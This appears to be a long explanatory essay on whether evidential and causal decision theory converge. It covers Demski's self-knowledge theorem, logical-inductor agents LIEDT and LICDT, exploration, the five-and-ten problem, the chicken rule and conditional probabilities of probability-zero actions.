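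| What the agent knows | edt(one-box) | edt(two-box) | cdt(one-box) | cdt(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its lean | $950,000 | $51,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| It leans towards one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| It leans towards two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Once the lean is known, two-boxing is $1,000 better whichever way the agent leans. A lean towards one-boxing gives a probability of 0.95 to the worse action, so only a lean towards two-boxing is consistent.

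That strategy also earns less, averaging $950 compared with $1,000,050 for leaning towards one-boxing. An EDT agent that evaluated whole strategies instead of actions would therefore choose to lean towards one-boxing. A CDT agent might not, because if the predictor worked from a hidden disposition that normally produces the lean, intervening on D would leave the contents of the box unchanged, and leaning towards two-boxing would earn $900 more.

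Demski acknowledged that evaluating strategies in this way would invalidate the theorem. He replied that an agent that knows its strategy gives every other strategy probability zero, so it cannot condition on choosing a different one. In a revised version of the argument, he called this reasoning much too fast. A reader made the related objection that an introspective EDT agent might include D in its network but still treat its action as evidence about D, and through D about the hidden causes, as ordinary EDT does. The first row of the table describes such an agent. The theorem excludes it by requiring the agent to know D before it evaluates anything, so the proof depends mainly on the assumption of self-knowledge.

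The theorem does not apply to agents that follow functional decision theory (FDT), a rival to both theories that chooses at a level above the action. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), FDT intervenes on a logical fact about the agent's decision function, whereas CDT intervenes on a physical fact about its act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) compares EDT, CDT and FDT on a single graph of Newcomb's problem, adding variables for the mechanisms behind the ordinary ones. CDT's formula does not include these mechanism variables. An FDT agent in the example above would lean towards one-boxing, because its decision function also determines what the predictor sees.

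### Approximate self-knowledge

The theorem makes the strong assumption that an agent knows its own strategy exactly, and it also has a problem with ties. In matching pennies, heads and tails are equally good at 50–50, so neither theory gives the agent a reason to keep exactly those probabilities. An agent that always resolved ties in favour of heads would abandon the 50–50 strategy and have no consistent strategy. Demski recognised that one could take this as an argument against ratifiability rather than for convergence, so he sketched an approximate version.

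In this version, each agent has a fixed selection function that converts its beliefs into a mixed strategy. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in belief cannot cause a large change in strategy. It must also pick the action with the highest expected utility whenever the expectations are defined and differ by more than ε. Near a tie, it moves gradually from one action to another. Continuity also replaces the exploration assumption.

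The agent need only know its strategy approximately. If d* is the strategy it will actually use, it must give probability zero to any strategy d for which

|ln d(a) − ln d*(a)| > ε

for some action a. All the strategies that the agent considers possible then give a nearly the same probability, so taking a is only weak evidence for one over another. Demski argued that the gap between the two expectations therefore shrinks to zero with ε.

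Learning that A = a can change the probability of any candidate strategy by a factor of at most e^(2ε), so if no payoff is larger than M, edt(a) and cdt(a) differ by at most (e^(2ε) − 1) × M. With Newcomb's payoffs and ε = 0.01, this limit is about $20,000, far more than the $1,000 at stake. It falls below $1,000 only when ε is less than about 0.0005. Approximate self-knowledge may therefore have to be very precise in problems with large prizes and small differences between actions.

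Demski used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that each selection function has an equilibrium. The possible mixed strategies form a solid shape without holes, which for two actions is a line segment. Brouwer proved that any continuous function from such a shape to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Here the function maps a strategy d to the strategy that the agent would select given the beliefs it would have if it knew it would use d. If the function leaves d unchanged, d is an equilibrium.

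The theorem guarantees an equilibrium for CDT and one for EDT, but as Demski noted, they may be far apart. He thought one could construct selection functions for both theories that come within ε of any equilibrium in the exact theorem. This would mean that some version of CDT behaves like some version of EDT, but not that every pair of versions does.

### How an agent comes to know its strategy

The theorem assumes that the agent has self-knowledge. Demski suggested that an agent might acquire it by reasoning about its own source code, by learning from similar situations, or by using a decision rule that searches for consistent strategies. He saw the proofs as versions of the tickle defence. Philosophers have studied the same step in more detail.

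In Eells's version of the defence, the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires plays the same role as D in Demski's proof. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) examines Huttegger's later attempt to explain how an agent could acquire this knowledge by deliberating. The agent repeatedly shifts probability towards whichever action currently looks better, and in the process comes to regard the state as independent of its action.

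Khan found that in Newcomb's problem this process leads to two-boxing no matter how the independence develops, because one-boxing looks better only while it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, and that increase eventually disappears.

The process is less reliable in Death in Damascus. In Khan's version, Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 units of utility, and fleeing reduces her utility by 1. Death is a reliable predictor and will go where it expects her to be. Once she regards Death's location as independent of her choice, staying is better if the probability that Death is in Aleppo is above 0.45, and fleeing is better if it is below. Whether her probability ends up above or below 0.45 can depend on how her deliberation goes. Khan concludes that reconciling EDT with CDT here requires questionable further assumptions. Self-knowledge makes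 the two theories' values equal, but it does not determine which beliefs the agent will have when it acquires that knowledge.

In *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, Demski (2017) proposed treating self-knowledge as a requirement of rationality. CDT does better than EDT in some cases where self-knowledge fails but worse in others, so he thought such failures could not justify CDT in general. He acknowledged that philosophers distinguish the two theories because they want a decision theory to guide agents with imperfect introspection too, but he expected advanced AI systems to face no fundamental barrier to introspection.

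### Can the agent trust its own coin?

Demski called implementability the shakiest of his assumptions. Randomised trials rely on the same assumption. A doctor who assigns a drug by tossing a coin can attribute any difference in recovery to the drug, because the coin has no connection with the patients' health. An exploring agent runs a similar trial on its own actions, but the trial fails if anything else in the problem is connected with the agent's source of randomness.

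*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a problem in which this happens. An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor has already simulated the agent and put $3 in the box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, the agent finds the money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. If they share a coin, the agent always picks the empty box and loses $1.

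With a shared coin, EDT values taking either box at −$1 and recommends taking neither. Physical CDT holds the simulation's choice fixed, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing the money, and taking that box seems to be worth at least $0.50. The disagreement remains even when the strategy is known, because the shared coin, like the strategy, is a parent of the action.

Exploration can cause the same trouble. In a comment on Demski's 2017 post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the result of an action often depends on why the agent took it. Suppose an agent means to cooperate, but a random bit makes it defect 5% of the time. Its partner can tell accidental defections from deliberate ones and punishes only the deliberate ones. The agent only ever defects by accident, so EDT predicts that defecting will be forgiven. CDT sets the action to "defect" without changing the probability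 of the random bit, so it predicts punishment 95% of the time. Demski agreed that this was a problem, though he still thought exploration revealed something about the structure of counterfactual reasoning.

### The law of logical causality

Demski proposed the law of logical causality to handle such cases, for agents that already know their own strategies. Under this rule, if learning about an event would change the probability an agent assigns to its own action, the agent must treat the event as an effect of that action. Demski later equated the rule with implementability.

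An agent that knows it leans towards two-boxing might give one-boxing a probability of 0.05. If the predictor sees only this leaning, learning its guess would not change that probability, so the agent need not treat the guess as an effect of its action. But if the predictor also foresees the random draw, learning its guess would change the probability to 0 or 1. The agent must then treat the guess as an effect of its action, so CDT, like EDT, recommends one-boxing, which is worth $1,000,000 against $1,000 for two-boxing.

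Even a very slight ability to foresee the draw can change the recommendation. Suppose the predictor foresees it with probability r and otherwise relies on the agent's lean. One-boxing is then better by r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, whichever way the agent leans. Under the law, both theories therefore recommend one-boxing when r exceeds 0.001.

Demski's defence of the law rests on how agents learn about causes. An agent that tries random actions and finds that something always matches them will conclude that its actions influence that thing. A parent of the action will therefore look like its child. For this reason, he suspected that problems violating implementability either misdescribe the causal structure or unfairly prevent the agent from learning it.

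The defence explains what an experimenting agent would come to believe, but not why the belief would be true. In the smoking lesion problem, the law makes no difference if the lesion works through the agent's strategy. But if the lesion makes the agent's hand slip after the agent has decided, the law requires the agent to treat the lesion as an effect of smoking, which Demski tentatively accepted. CDT then agrees with EDT, but only because the agent falsely believes that smoking causes the lesion. The agent could correct this belief by looking at a scan taken before it first smoked.

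Demski soon became less confident, because he found that the XOR Blackmail problem violates implementability without seeming unfair. In 2018, he still considered the assumption the hardest of the four to accept, and admitted that none of his arguments for it was conclusive.

He also came to doubt the idea of a mixed strategy. An agent takes a single action, and only some agents choose probabilities first and then randomise. Even for those agents, he wrote, implementability implies an absurd degree of trust in the randomisation. In his revised argument, D therefore stands for the agent's beliefs about what it will do, and the action follows from those beliefs without any random draw. Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob, who predicts her fairly well. If she leans towards rock, she expects him to play paper, so she shifts to scissors. She keeps shifting like this until she has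 to act. Because she has an incentive to be unpredictable, she stays uncertain about her own choice.

If Alice knows her beliefs almost exactly, she can learn little from her action about the hidden causes of those beliefs, as long as the causes vary smoothly with her beliefs. This smoothness condition again excludes a sufficiently good predictor, because if Bob could read her beliefs exactly and apply her decision rule to them, his prediction would switch at the same point as her action.

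### Two distant copies

Distant copies of a deterministic agent pose a further problem for implementability. *Can you control the past* describes a case in which you and a perfect copy of you each choose between sending the other a million dollars and taking a thousand for yourself. Since you will both make the same choice, under EDT sending the money is worth $1,000,000 and taking the thousand is worth $1,000. Under physical CDT, your choice cannot affect your copy's, so taking the thousand is better by $1,000 whatever the copy does.

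The law requires each agent to treat the other's action as an effect of its own. But a causal network cannot contain loops, so the two actions cannot each be an effect of the other. Demski replies that an agent logically controls its perfect copy. This avoids the loop because the output of their shared program is a single mathematical fact. If A stands for that output, both physical actions are effects of A, and logical CDT recommends sending the money.

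The loop returns if the agents are merely similar. A reader pointed out to Demski that two decisions can be logically correlated without being identical. Suppose two different programs make the same choice 90% of the time. There is no single output that both agents control. Each agent could draw a network in which its own choice comes first, but the two networks would contradict each other about which choice causes which, so the arrows would represent each agent's point of view rather than a causal order in the world.

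In a reply, Demski concedes that physical CDT and EDT do not converge in the copies case. Each copy knows its strategy, but the other copy also repeats every later step of the computation, including any pseudo-random draw, so knowing the strategy cannot screen off one copy's action from the other's. The theories agree only if CDT uses a different account of causes in exactly the cases where they would otherwise disagree. The theorem assumes implementability, so it gives a defender of physical CDT no reason to accept that change.

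*Functional Decision Theory* raises an independent objection to the physical account. In its version of Death in Damascus, Carl knows that Death will predict him perfectly, even if he uses pseudo-random numbers. He follows Joyce's procedure until he is indifferent between the two cities. Someone then offers him, for a price of 1, a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of survival. Carl declines, even though he knows he will die without it. Physical CDT holds Death's location fixed when it evaluates his options, so each city already appears to give him a chance of survival.

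## What do agents built on logical induction choose?

Demski's theorem assumes that an agent knows its own strategy. A program that cannot finish simulating itself has no obvious way to learn its strategy, but a logical inductor can. Demski studied two agents that rely on logical inductors, one meant to follow EDT and the other CDT, and found that they make the same choices in two versions of Newcomb's problem.

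### Probabilities as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 0.7 must buy and sell shares at 70 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. Traders place orders, which must vary continuously with the prices. Each trader is a program whose running time is at most polynomial in the number of days.

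A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible on a given day if it occurs under some assignment of truth values consistent with what the prover has listed by then. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover lists the statement, the trader could lose everything it has spent. After that, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

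A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for every theorem prover of this kind. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders as the days pass and uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find prices that none of them can exploit.

An inductor's other useful properties follow from this requirement, because an inductor without them would let some trader make unlimited profits. Suppose the inductor kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 5 cents for digits too far out to compute in time. A trader could buy those shares and win one time in ten, so the price must approach 10 cents. For similar reasons, about 80% of the statements that the inductor prices near 80 cents turn out to be true, provided that the proportion converges.

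These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that replacing all of an inductor's prices on day 23 with nonsense would still leave it a logical inductor. The results below therefore describe what agents eventually do, and agents may behave differently for a very long time first.

### How an inductor learns to predict its own agent

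A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, so an agent built on one needs a rule for turning them into actions. Let Pₙ be the inductor's probabilities on day n, and let Aₙ be the action of an agent that uses them. "Aₙ = a" is a claim about the output of a program, so traders can bet on it. If the agent takes action a on 90% of days and the price of this claim stays at 60 cents, a trader can profit by buying every day. The inductor must therefore learn how often the agent takes each action and any pattern in its choices that a fast program could detect.

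The inductor also learns its own probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its estimate of a probability it currently assigns becomes arbitrarily accurate over time. If p is the probability that Pₙ gives to one-boxing, an agent using Pₙ eventually knows p almost exactly. Demski's revised argument requires this knowledge of D.

A logical inductor can have this self-knowledge without contradiction. Take a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor prices it below 80 cents on day n. Traders should buy if the price is below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price converges to 80 cents. It gets so close that traders cannot tell which side it is on, because their orders cannot react sharply to tiny differences. To them the sentence resembles a biased coin that comes up true 80% of the time. A program with enough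 time could still compute the exact price and determine whether the sentence is true.

This lets a deterministic agent behave as if it had a mixed strategy. Suppose the agent plays matching pennies and wins if the coins differ. Its opponent shows heads with probability p, which is the probability the agent's inductor assigns to the agent showing heads. The agent does better with heads if p is below 0.5 and with tails if p is above 0.5. "The agent shows heads" is then a paradoxical sentence, so p converges to 0.5, and the inductor cannot predict what the agent will do even though the agent does not randomize.

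### LIEDT and LICDT

Demski's two agents are called LIEDT and LICDT, where "LI" stands for "logical inductor". Each agent explores when a paradoxical sentence Sₙ is true, which happens exactly when Pₙ(Sₙ) is below a small number ε. It then takes whichever action it considers least likely, given that it is exploring. This spreads exploration evenly, so an agent with two actions explores each on a fraction ε/2 of days. Neither the inductor nor any other program that runs in polynomial time can predict exploration much better than by giving it a probability of ε.

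On all other days, each agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. They calculate it differently:

LIEDT: Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a)

LICDT: Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ)

Here Uₙ is the utility on day n, and Eₙ is the expectation according to Pₙ. LIEDT conditions on taking the action, whereas LICDT conditions on taking it as an exploration. LICDT in effect treats its explorations as a randomised trial, which is meant to remove any correlation that comes from its reasons for choosing. Both agents add what they observe to the list of proved statements, so they always condition on their observations.

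Exploration keeps both formulas defined and ensures that bets about every action are eventually settled. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by comparing conditional expectations, without exploring. This agent may never learn to take the $10. If the early prices make taking the $10 look bad, the agent takes the $5, and nothing corrects those prices.

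### Newcomb's problem with an equally good predictor

In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the agent's own inductor and fills the opaque box with probability p, the inductor's probability that the agent will one-box. A full box is worth 10, and one-boxing yields 1 less than two-boxing with the same box contents. The expected payoff is therefore 10p − 1 for one-boxing and 10p for two-boxing.

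An agent that is unsure of p might still one-box, because one-boxing would be evidence that p is high. The table shows how LIEDT's expectations change as it becomes more certain.

| What the agent believes about p | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| It is 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| It is 0.5 | 4 | 5 |

As the inductor learns its own probabilities, LIEDT's uncertainty about p shrinks towards zero. Its expectations approach 10p − 1 for one-boxing and 10p for two-boxing, so two-boxing is better by 1 whatever p is. (Demski's proof leaves out the factor of 10, which doesn't affect the comparison.) From some day on, LIEDT two-boxes except when it explores. LICDT does the same, because the contents of the box depend only on p, and exploring reveals nothing more about p.

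LIEDT earns much less by two-boxing than it could by one-boxing. An agent that one-boxes with probability p earns 10p − p = 9p on average. Once LIEDT has settled on two-boxing, p is ε/2. If ε is 0.01, LIEDT averages 0.045, while an agent that one-boxed except when exploring would average 8.955. An agent would earn the highest possible payoff, 10, by two-boxing when the inductor assigns probability 1 to one-boxing, but an inductor would learn not to make that mistake repeatedly.

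### Predictors that know more than the agent

The result changes if the predictor knows the action itself. The box is then full exactly when the agent one-boxes, so one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth nothing. The agent can no longer infer what is in the box from p, and LIEDT one-boxes. LICDT does too, because the box is full whenever its exploration makes it one-box. The predictor can foresee this exploration, which looks random only to programs that cannot calculate which side of ε the price of Sₙ falls on.

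For these agents, an action remains correlated with a prediction only if the predictor knows more about the action than the agent does. If the prediction depends only on information the inductor already has, the action adds no evidence about it. The predictor doesn't need to be perfect, though, since both agents one-box if it foresees the action with probability above 0.1 and otherwise relies on p.

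The two agents can choose differently if the predictor knows more about their deliberate choices than about their exploration. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a post about games between logical inductors, gives an example based on matching pennies. The opponent can calculate the agent's deliberate choice and always matches it, but cannot foresee when the agent will explore. Suppose the agent earns 1 if the coins differ, 0.1 if both show heads and nothing if both show tails.

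The agent can't win by choosing deliberately, so its best option is to keep showing heads and collect 0.1. LIEDT comes close to doing this. When it shows tails while exploring, it usually fools the opponent and earns 1, which raises its estimate of the payoff from tails. It then shows tails deliberately just often enough to bring the average for tails back down to 0.1. As exploration becomes rarer, these deliberate tails take up fewer rounds, and LIEDT averages about 0.1.

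LICDT does worse because it counts only what happens when it explores, and the opponent cannot reliably match it then. Let q be the probability that its deliberate choice is heads, and suppose that exploring reveals nothing about that choice. Exploring into heads is worth 0.1q + (1 − q), and exploring into tails is worth q. Heads is therefore better only if q is below about 0.53, which makes "LICDT deliberately chooses heads" another paradoxical sentence. As a result, LICDT deliberately shows heads about 53% of the time. The opponent matches it each time, so LICDT's average payoff is only about 0.05.

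### Fair problems

Demski excluded cases like this from his comparison because an environment that responds to the agent's reasons, and not just to its action, could punish one decision theory in particular. He called a decision problem fair if it meets two conditions. First, the long-run probabilities of the agent's actions must determine the long-run expected utility of each action, whichever agent is acting. Second, an action's expected utility must be the same whether the agent takes it deliberately or by exploring.

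To see why the second condition matters, suppose LIEDT settles on one action. It takes the others only when exploring, so its expectations can differ from LICDT's only for the action it has settled on. For example, say action a yields 5 when taken deliberately and 1 when taken in exploration, while action b always yields 3. If ε is 0.01 and LIEDT has settled on action a, it values that action at about 4.98 and keeps taking it. LICDT values action a at 1 and takes b.

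In a fair problem, the two agents also have the same equilibria. Demski noted that at least one equilibrium exists if expected utilities vary continuously with the probabilities, and that any agent that settles down must settle on an equilibrium. But an agent might never settle. According to the post on correlated equilibria, the only equilibrium in some games is unstable, so any small departure from it gives the players a reason to move further away.

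Even if both agents settle, they may reach different equilibria, as in Skyrms's example. If the inductor replaces the demon, action 1 yields p, the inductor's probability that the agent will take action 1, and action 2 yields 2(1 − p). An agent can settle on nearly always taking either action.

Which equilibrium an agent reaches can depend on accidents in the inductor's early prices. The post on correlated equilibria illustrates this with Chicken, a game where each of two drivers wants to go straight while the other swerves, and both suffer badly if neither swerves. Suppose a rich trader in one driver's inductor makes swerving look bad on even days, and a rich trader in the other's makes it look bad on odd days. Each driver learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders lose their money, because a driver that explores by going straight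 on the wrong day crashes. The post presents this as a plausible argument, not a proof.

### What Demski proved and what he conjectured

Demski's proof that LIEDT and LICDT behave alike covers only a very simple class of problems, in which utility depends only on the action and no two actions have the same utility. Exploration gives both agents enough experience to rank the actions correctly, so they take the best one whenever they are not exploring. The theorem covers Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where one-boxing always yields 9 and two-boxing always yields 0, but not the version in which the predictor relies on p.

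His conjecture covers both versions. He called a problem deterministically fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's action and the probabilities its inductor gave to its actions. He conjectured that if the payoff also varies continuously with those probabilities, LICDT and LIEDT can converge to exactly the same mixed strategies. An agent can converge to a strategy if it would do so with some logical inductor.

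The part about expected values is relatively easy. The reasoning about Newcomb's problem applies to every problem of this kind, because the inductor learns its own probabilities and exploration gives it no further information about them. Both agents' expectations for an action therefore approach the payoff for that action at the current probabilities. Whether the agents behave the same way remains open, because when two actions are nearly tied, tiny errors in the expectations determine which one an agent takes, and those errors may differ between LIEDT and LICDT. Even if the conjecture is true, a particular LICDT agent and a particular LIEDT agent could settle on different actions in the version of Skyrms's problem above.

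Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The closest result is the main theorem of *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*. In it, several logical inductors play the same game repeatedly, each choosing the move with the highest conditional expectation. The theorem assumes that, in the long run, a player's own move gives it no evidence about the others' moves. Under that assumption, causal and evidential reasoning lead to the same moves, and the players approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player could gain by switching after learning its own move.

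The result depends largely on this assumption, which removes the evidence on which the two theories disagree. The assumption fails for exact copies that use the same inductor, because each copy's move reveals the other's, even when they explore. In a prisoner's dilemma between such copies, LIEDT and LICDT both learn to cooperate.

Demski later worked on a different approach to choice under logical uncertainty in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). The paper starts by criticizing the dominant theories of rational choice for assuming that an agent can carry out every relevant computation.

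### Do the agents deserve their names?

In Newcomb's problem, LIEDT two-boxes when the predictor knows only what the agent knows, and LICDT one-boxes when the predictor is perfect. People usually expect the opposite from EDT and CDT. LICDT also pays in XOR Blackmail, which people usually cite in CDT's favour. One could conclude that neither agent implements its theory well.

Demski disagreed. He thought both agents followed their theories but had two additional features. Both in effect choose ratifiably, because an inductor learns its agent's strategy. LICDT also learns about causes by exploring, so it treats a better-informed predictor's guess as an effect of its own action, as the law of logical causality requires.

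Demski also questioned the assumption that EDT must one-box in Newcomb's problem. If the agent already knows what the predictor observed, any remaining correlation between its action and the prediction is logical, and whether the agent should believe in that correlation depends on how it handles logical uncertainty. In his version of the problem, a logical inductor eventually finds no such correlation.

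This is a good defence of LIEDT, which maximises conditional expected utility according to its own probabilities, as EDT requires. It is less convincing for LICDT, whose formula contains no intervention. Conditioning on exploration can replace an intervention only if exploration is independent of everything else that matters, and it is not independent if a predictor can calculate Sₙ. Physical CDT recommends two-boxing however much the predictor knows, so its defenders can accept all of Demski's results about LICDT and still deny that LICDT follows CDT. Demski acknowledged that the similarity between his two agents was fairly obvious from their definitions.

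The agents are also not independent evidence for the convergence thesis. In a comment on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a 2018 post about a rival design, Demski wrote that the thesis first appealed to him partly because it captured so well how logical induction naturally works. He added that logical inductors satisfy the theorem's assumption of self-knowledge, but that agents that use them can do quite badly when the environment is entangled with their source of randomness.

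## What can be said about actions the agent is sure it will not take?

Demski's network theorem and both of his logical-induction agents rely on exploration to keep the probability of every action above zero. Without exploration, an agent may become certain that it will not take some action. That action then has a causal expectation but no conditional one, so the two cannot be compared as the convergence thesis requires. A supporter of the thesis must explain why no action ever has probability zero, or find a sensible way to define the conditional expectation when one does.

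### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but if it can prove facts about itself, it may find a proof that leads it to take the $5.

In the example, the agent knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

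Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". P looks false, but it follows from Löb's theorem. According to this theorem, if a formal system can prove that P is true if provable, then it can prove P itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
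4. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because in logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false.
5. P is therefore true if it is provable, and the agent's formal system can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Thinking longer does not help, because the agent makes P true by acting on it.

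The example is admittedly slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $10 only by default. An agent that looked for any proofs about the two payoffs, shortest first, would take the $10, because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But spurious proofs can also be short. If the environment's code is more complicated, the proofs of the true payoffs get longer, and the agent may find the spurious ones first.

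An agent that uses probabilities can make the same mistake. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it can value the $10 at nothing without contradicting its other beliefs, which gives it a reason to take the $5. This is how Garrabrant's non-exploring agent keeps taking the $5. A trader with most of the market's wealth bets that the outcome will be bad if the agent takes the $10. The agent takes the $5, so the market cancels the bet and the trader can repeat it the next day without losing money.

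### Is a little doubt enough?

Real agents are rarely certain of what they will do, if only because their hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that if an action has a small probability, the expectation conditional on it is defined but not necessarily reasonable. In their example, an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits.

Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and damage is worth −100. Then edt(right) is 10 − 100 = −90, so the EDT agent goes left. CDT leaves the tiny chance of damage unchanged when it sets the action, so cdt(right) is almost 10. The EDT agent goes left because going right would be a sign of damage, but that is true only because the undamaged agent always goes left. The network theorem excludes this case because the cosmic ray, as well as the agent's strategy, is a cause of the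 action.

### Forced exploration

Exploration replaces such accidents with deliberate trials. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 at random soon learns that this action is worth $10. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it might treat exploration as a separate case and fail to apply what it learned to its ordinary choices.

But as Kokotajlo's example of forgiven defections showed, an action may have a different result when the agent takes it deliberately than when it takes it at random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine that an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go unpunished as an anomaly, but the interviewer would not hire an agent with a policy of stealing. The agent's experience of random theft would therefore make stealing look better than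 it is.

Garrabrant's exploring agent learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it, much as LIEDT learns to two-box against an equally good predictor. The opponent learns to expect defection, and both end up worse off than if they had kept cooperating.

Demski still found exploration informative because some agents that reason by proof behave like exploring agents whose exploration rate has shrunk to zero. They explore only in hypothetical situations that their logic cannot rule out. He added that this seems to work only when the agent already knows the structure of its situation. An agent that has to learn the structure must actually explore.

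This reply explains why exploration is useful but does not remove the objection. Demski later proposed that an agent instead experiment only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by experimenting. Its experiments would then be deliberate choices, though a predictor could still treat them differently from choices made for their immediate payoff.

### The chicken rule

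The proof-based agents that Demski had in mind follow the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) credited the idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it made its observations.) Slepnev's agent can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a statement is provable. The agent first applies the chicken rule, then looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest provable payoff.

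The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The environment's code is enough to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. If the agent's formal system also proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, the two results together would prove that the agent does not take the $10. But the rule would then make the agent take it, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only truths, so it cannot prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. Slepnev used the same reasoning to show that his agent one-boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's code.

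Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, proved that a simple class of agents needs something like this rule. These agents know the order in which they check the possible payoffs of each action. One that begins by checking whether the $5 yields $5 and whether the $10 yields nothing will take the $5. The only kind of search that guarantees the best action in every problem begins with the highest possible payoff for every action. If an agent using this search could prove that it would not take an action, it would credit that action with the highest payoff and take one that looked equally good, which amounts to playing chicken.

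Benson-Tilsen nevertheless found the rule unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

The chicken rule guarantees that the agent cannot rule out any action, but it does not guarantee that the agent imagines the action sensibly. The agent may be able to imagine taking an action only by imagining that its logic is inconsistent and has triggered the rule. The Troll Bridge problem, described below, relies on this possibility.

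### Conditional probability without division

Another remedy is to change the definition of conditional probability. Suppose a computer picks a point at random on a line segment. The probability that it picks the exact midpoint is zero, and so is the probability that it picks the left end. Given that it picked one of the two, it seems reasonable to assign each a probability of one half, but the ratio formula gives no answer because it would require dividing by zero.

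In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) used cases of this general kind to argue that the ratio formula is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* explains that Hájek and others prefer to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. Karl Popper had given axioms for this approach, under which P(U = u | A = a) exists even when P(A = a) is zero and equals the usual ratio when it is not.

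Under these axioms, edt(a) has a value for every action, but the value can be almost anything. Pruss (2015) notes in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* that probabilities conditional on events of probability zero have no logical connection with the ordinary probabilities. The two sets can come from different Popper functions, and the combination still satisfies the axioms. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 may therefore expect $10, or nothing, if it takes the other bill. CDT and EDT can agree about untaken actions under Popper's axioms, but the axioms give no reason to expect that they will.

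Infinitesimal probabilities have a similar effect. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the agent gives taking the $10 an infinitesimal probability δ, and gives taking it and receiving $10 a probability of 0.9δ, then its probability of receiving $10 if it takes the $10 is 0.9δ/δ, or 0.9. Demski pointed out that a result of Vann McGee's lets one translate between Popper's functions and infinitesimal probabilities.

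Demski used infinitesimals to extend the network theorem to agents that never explore. The probability of the action cancels in the proof even if it is infinitesimal, so the two expectations are equal for every action. The result still requires that only the agent's strategy influences the action. If a cosmic ray of infinitesimal probability is the only thing that could make the agent go right, the infinitesimal cancels and edt(right) is still −90. Demski acknowledged that infinitesimals alone do not solve the problem, because it is far from obvious how to choose them for logical statements.

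### Agents that explore less and less

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to choose the conditional expectations for actions the agent is sure it will not take. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018), she observed that an agent that wrongly takes the $5 is in an extremely unstable equilibrium. As soon as it gives the $10 any probability, its conditional expectations become correct and it changes its mind. Her version of EDT, called conditional-oracle EDT (COEDT), excludes such equilibria.

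A COEDT agent asks an oracle whether it is more likely to win if it takes one action or the other. The agent's choice depends on the answer, which is itself about that choice, so the two must be consistent. If the agent never takes the $10, an ordinary oracle may give any answer about what happens if it does. Taylor therefore considers a sequence of random oracles in which every possible pattern of answers has a positive probability. The agent then takes each bill at least occasionally, so every conditional probability is defined. She allows only oracles that are limits of such sequences, or mixtures of those limits.

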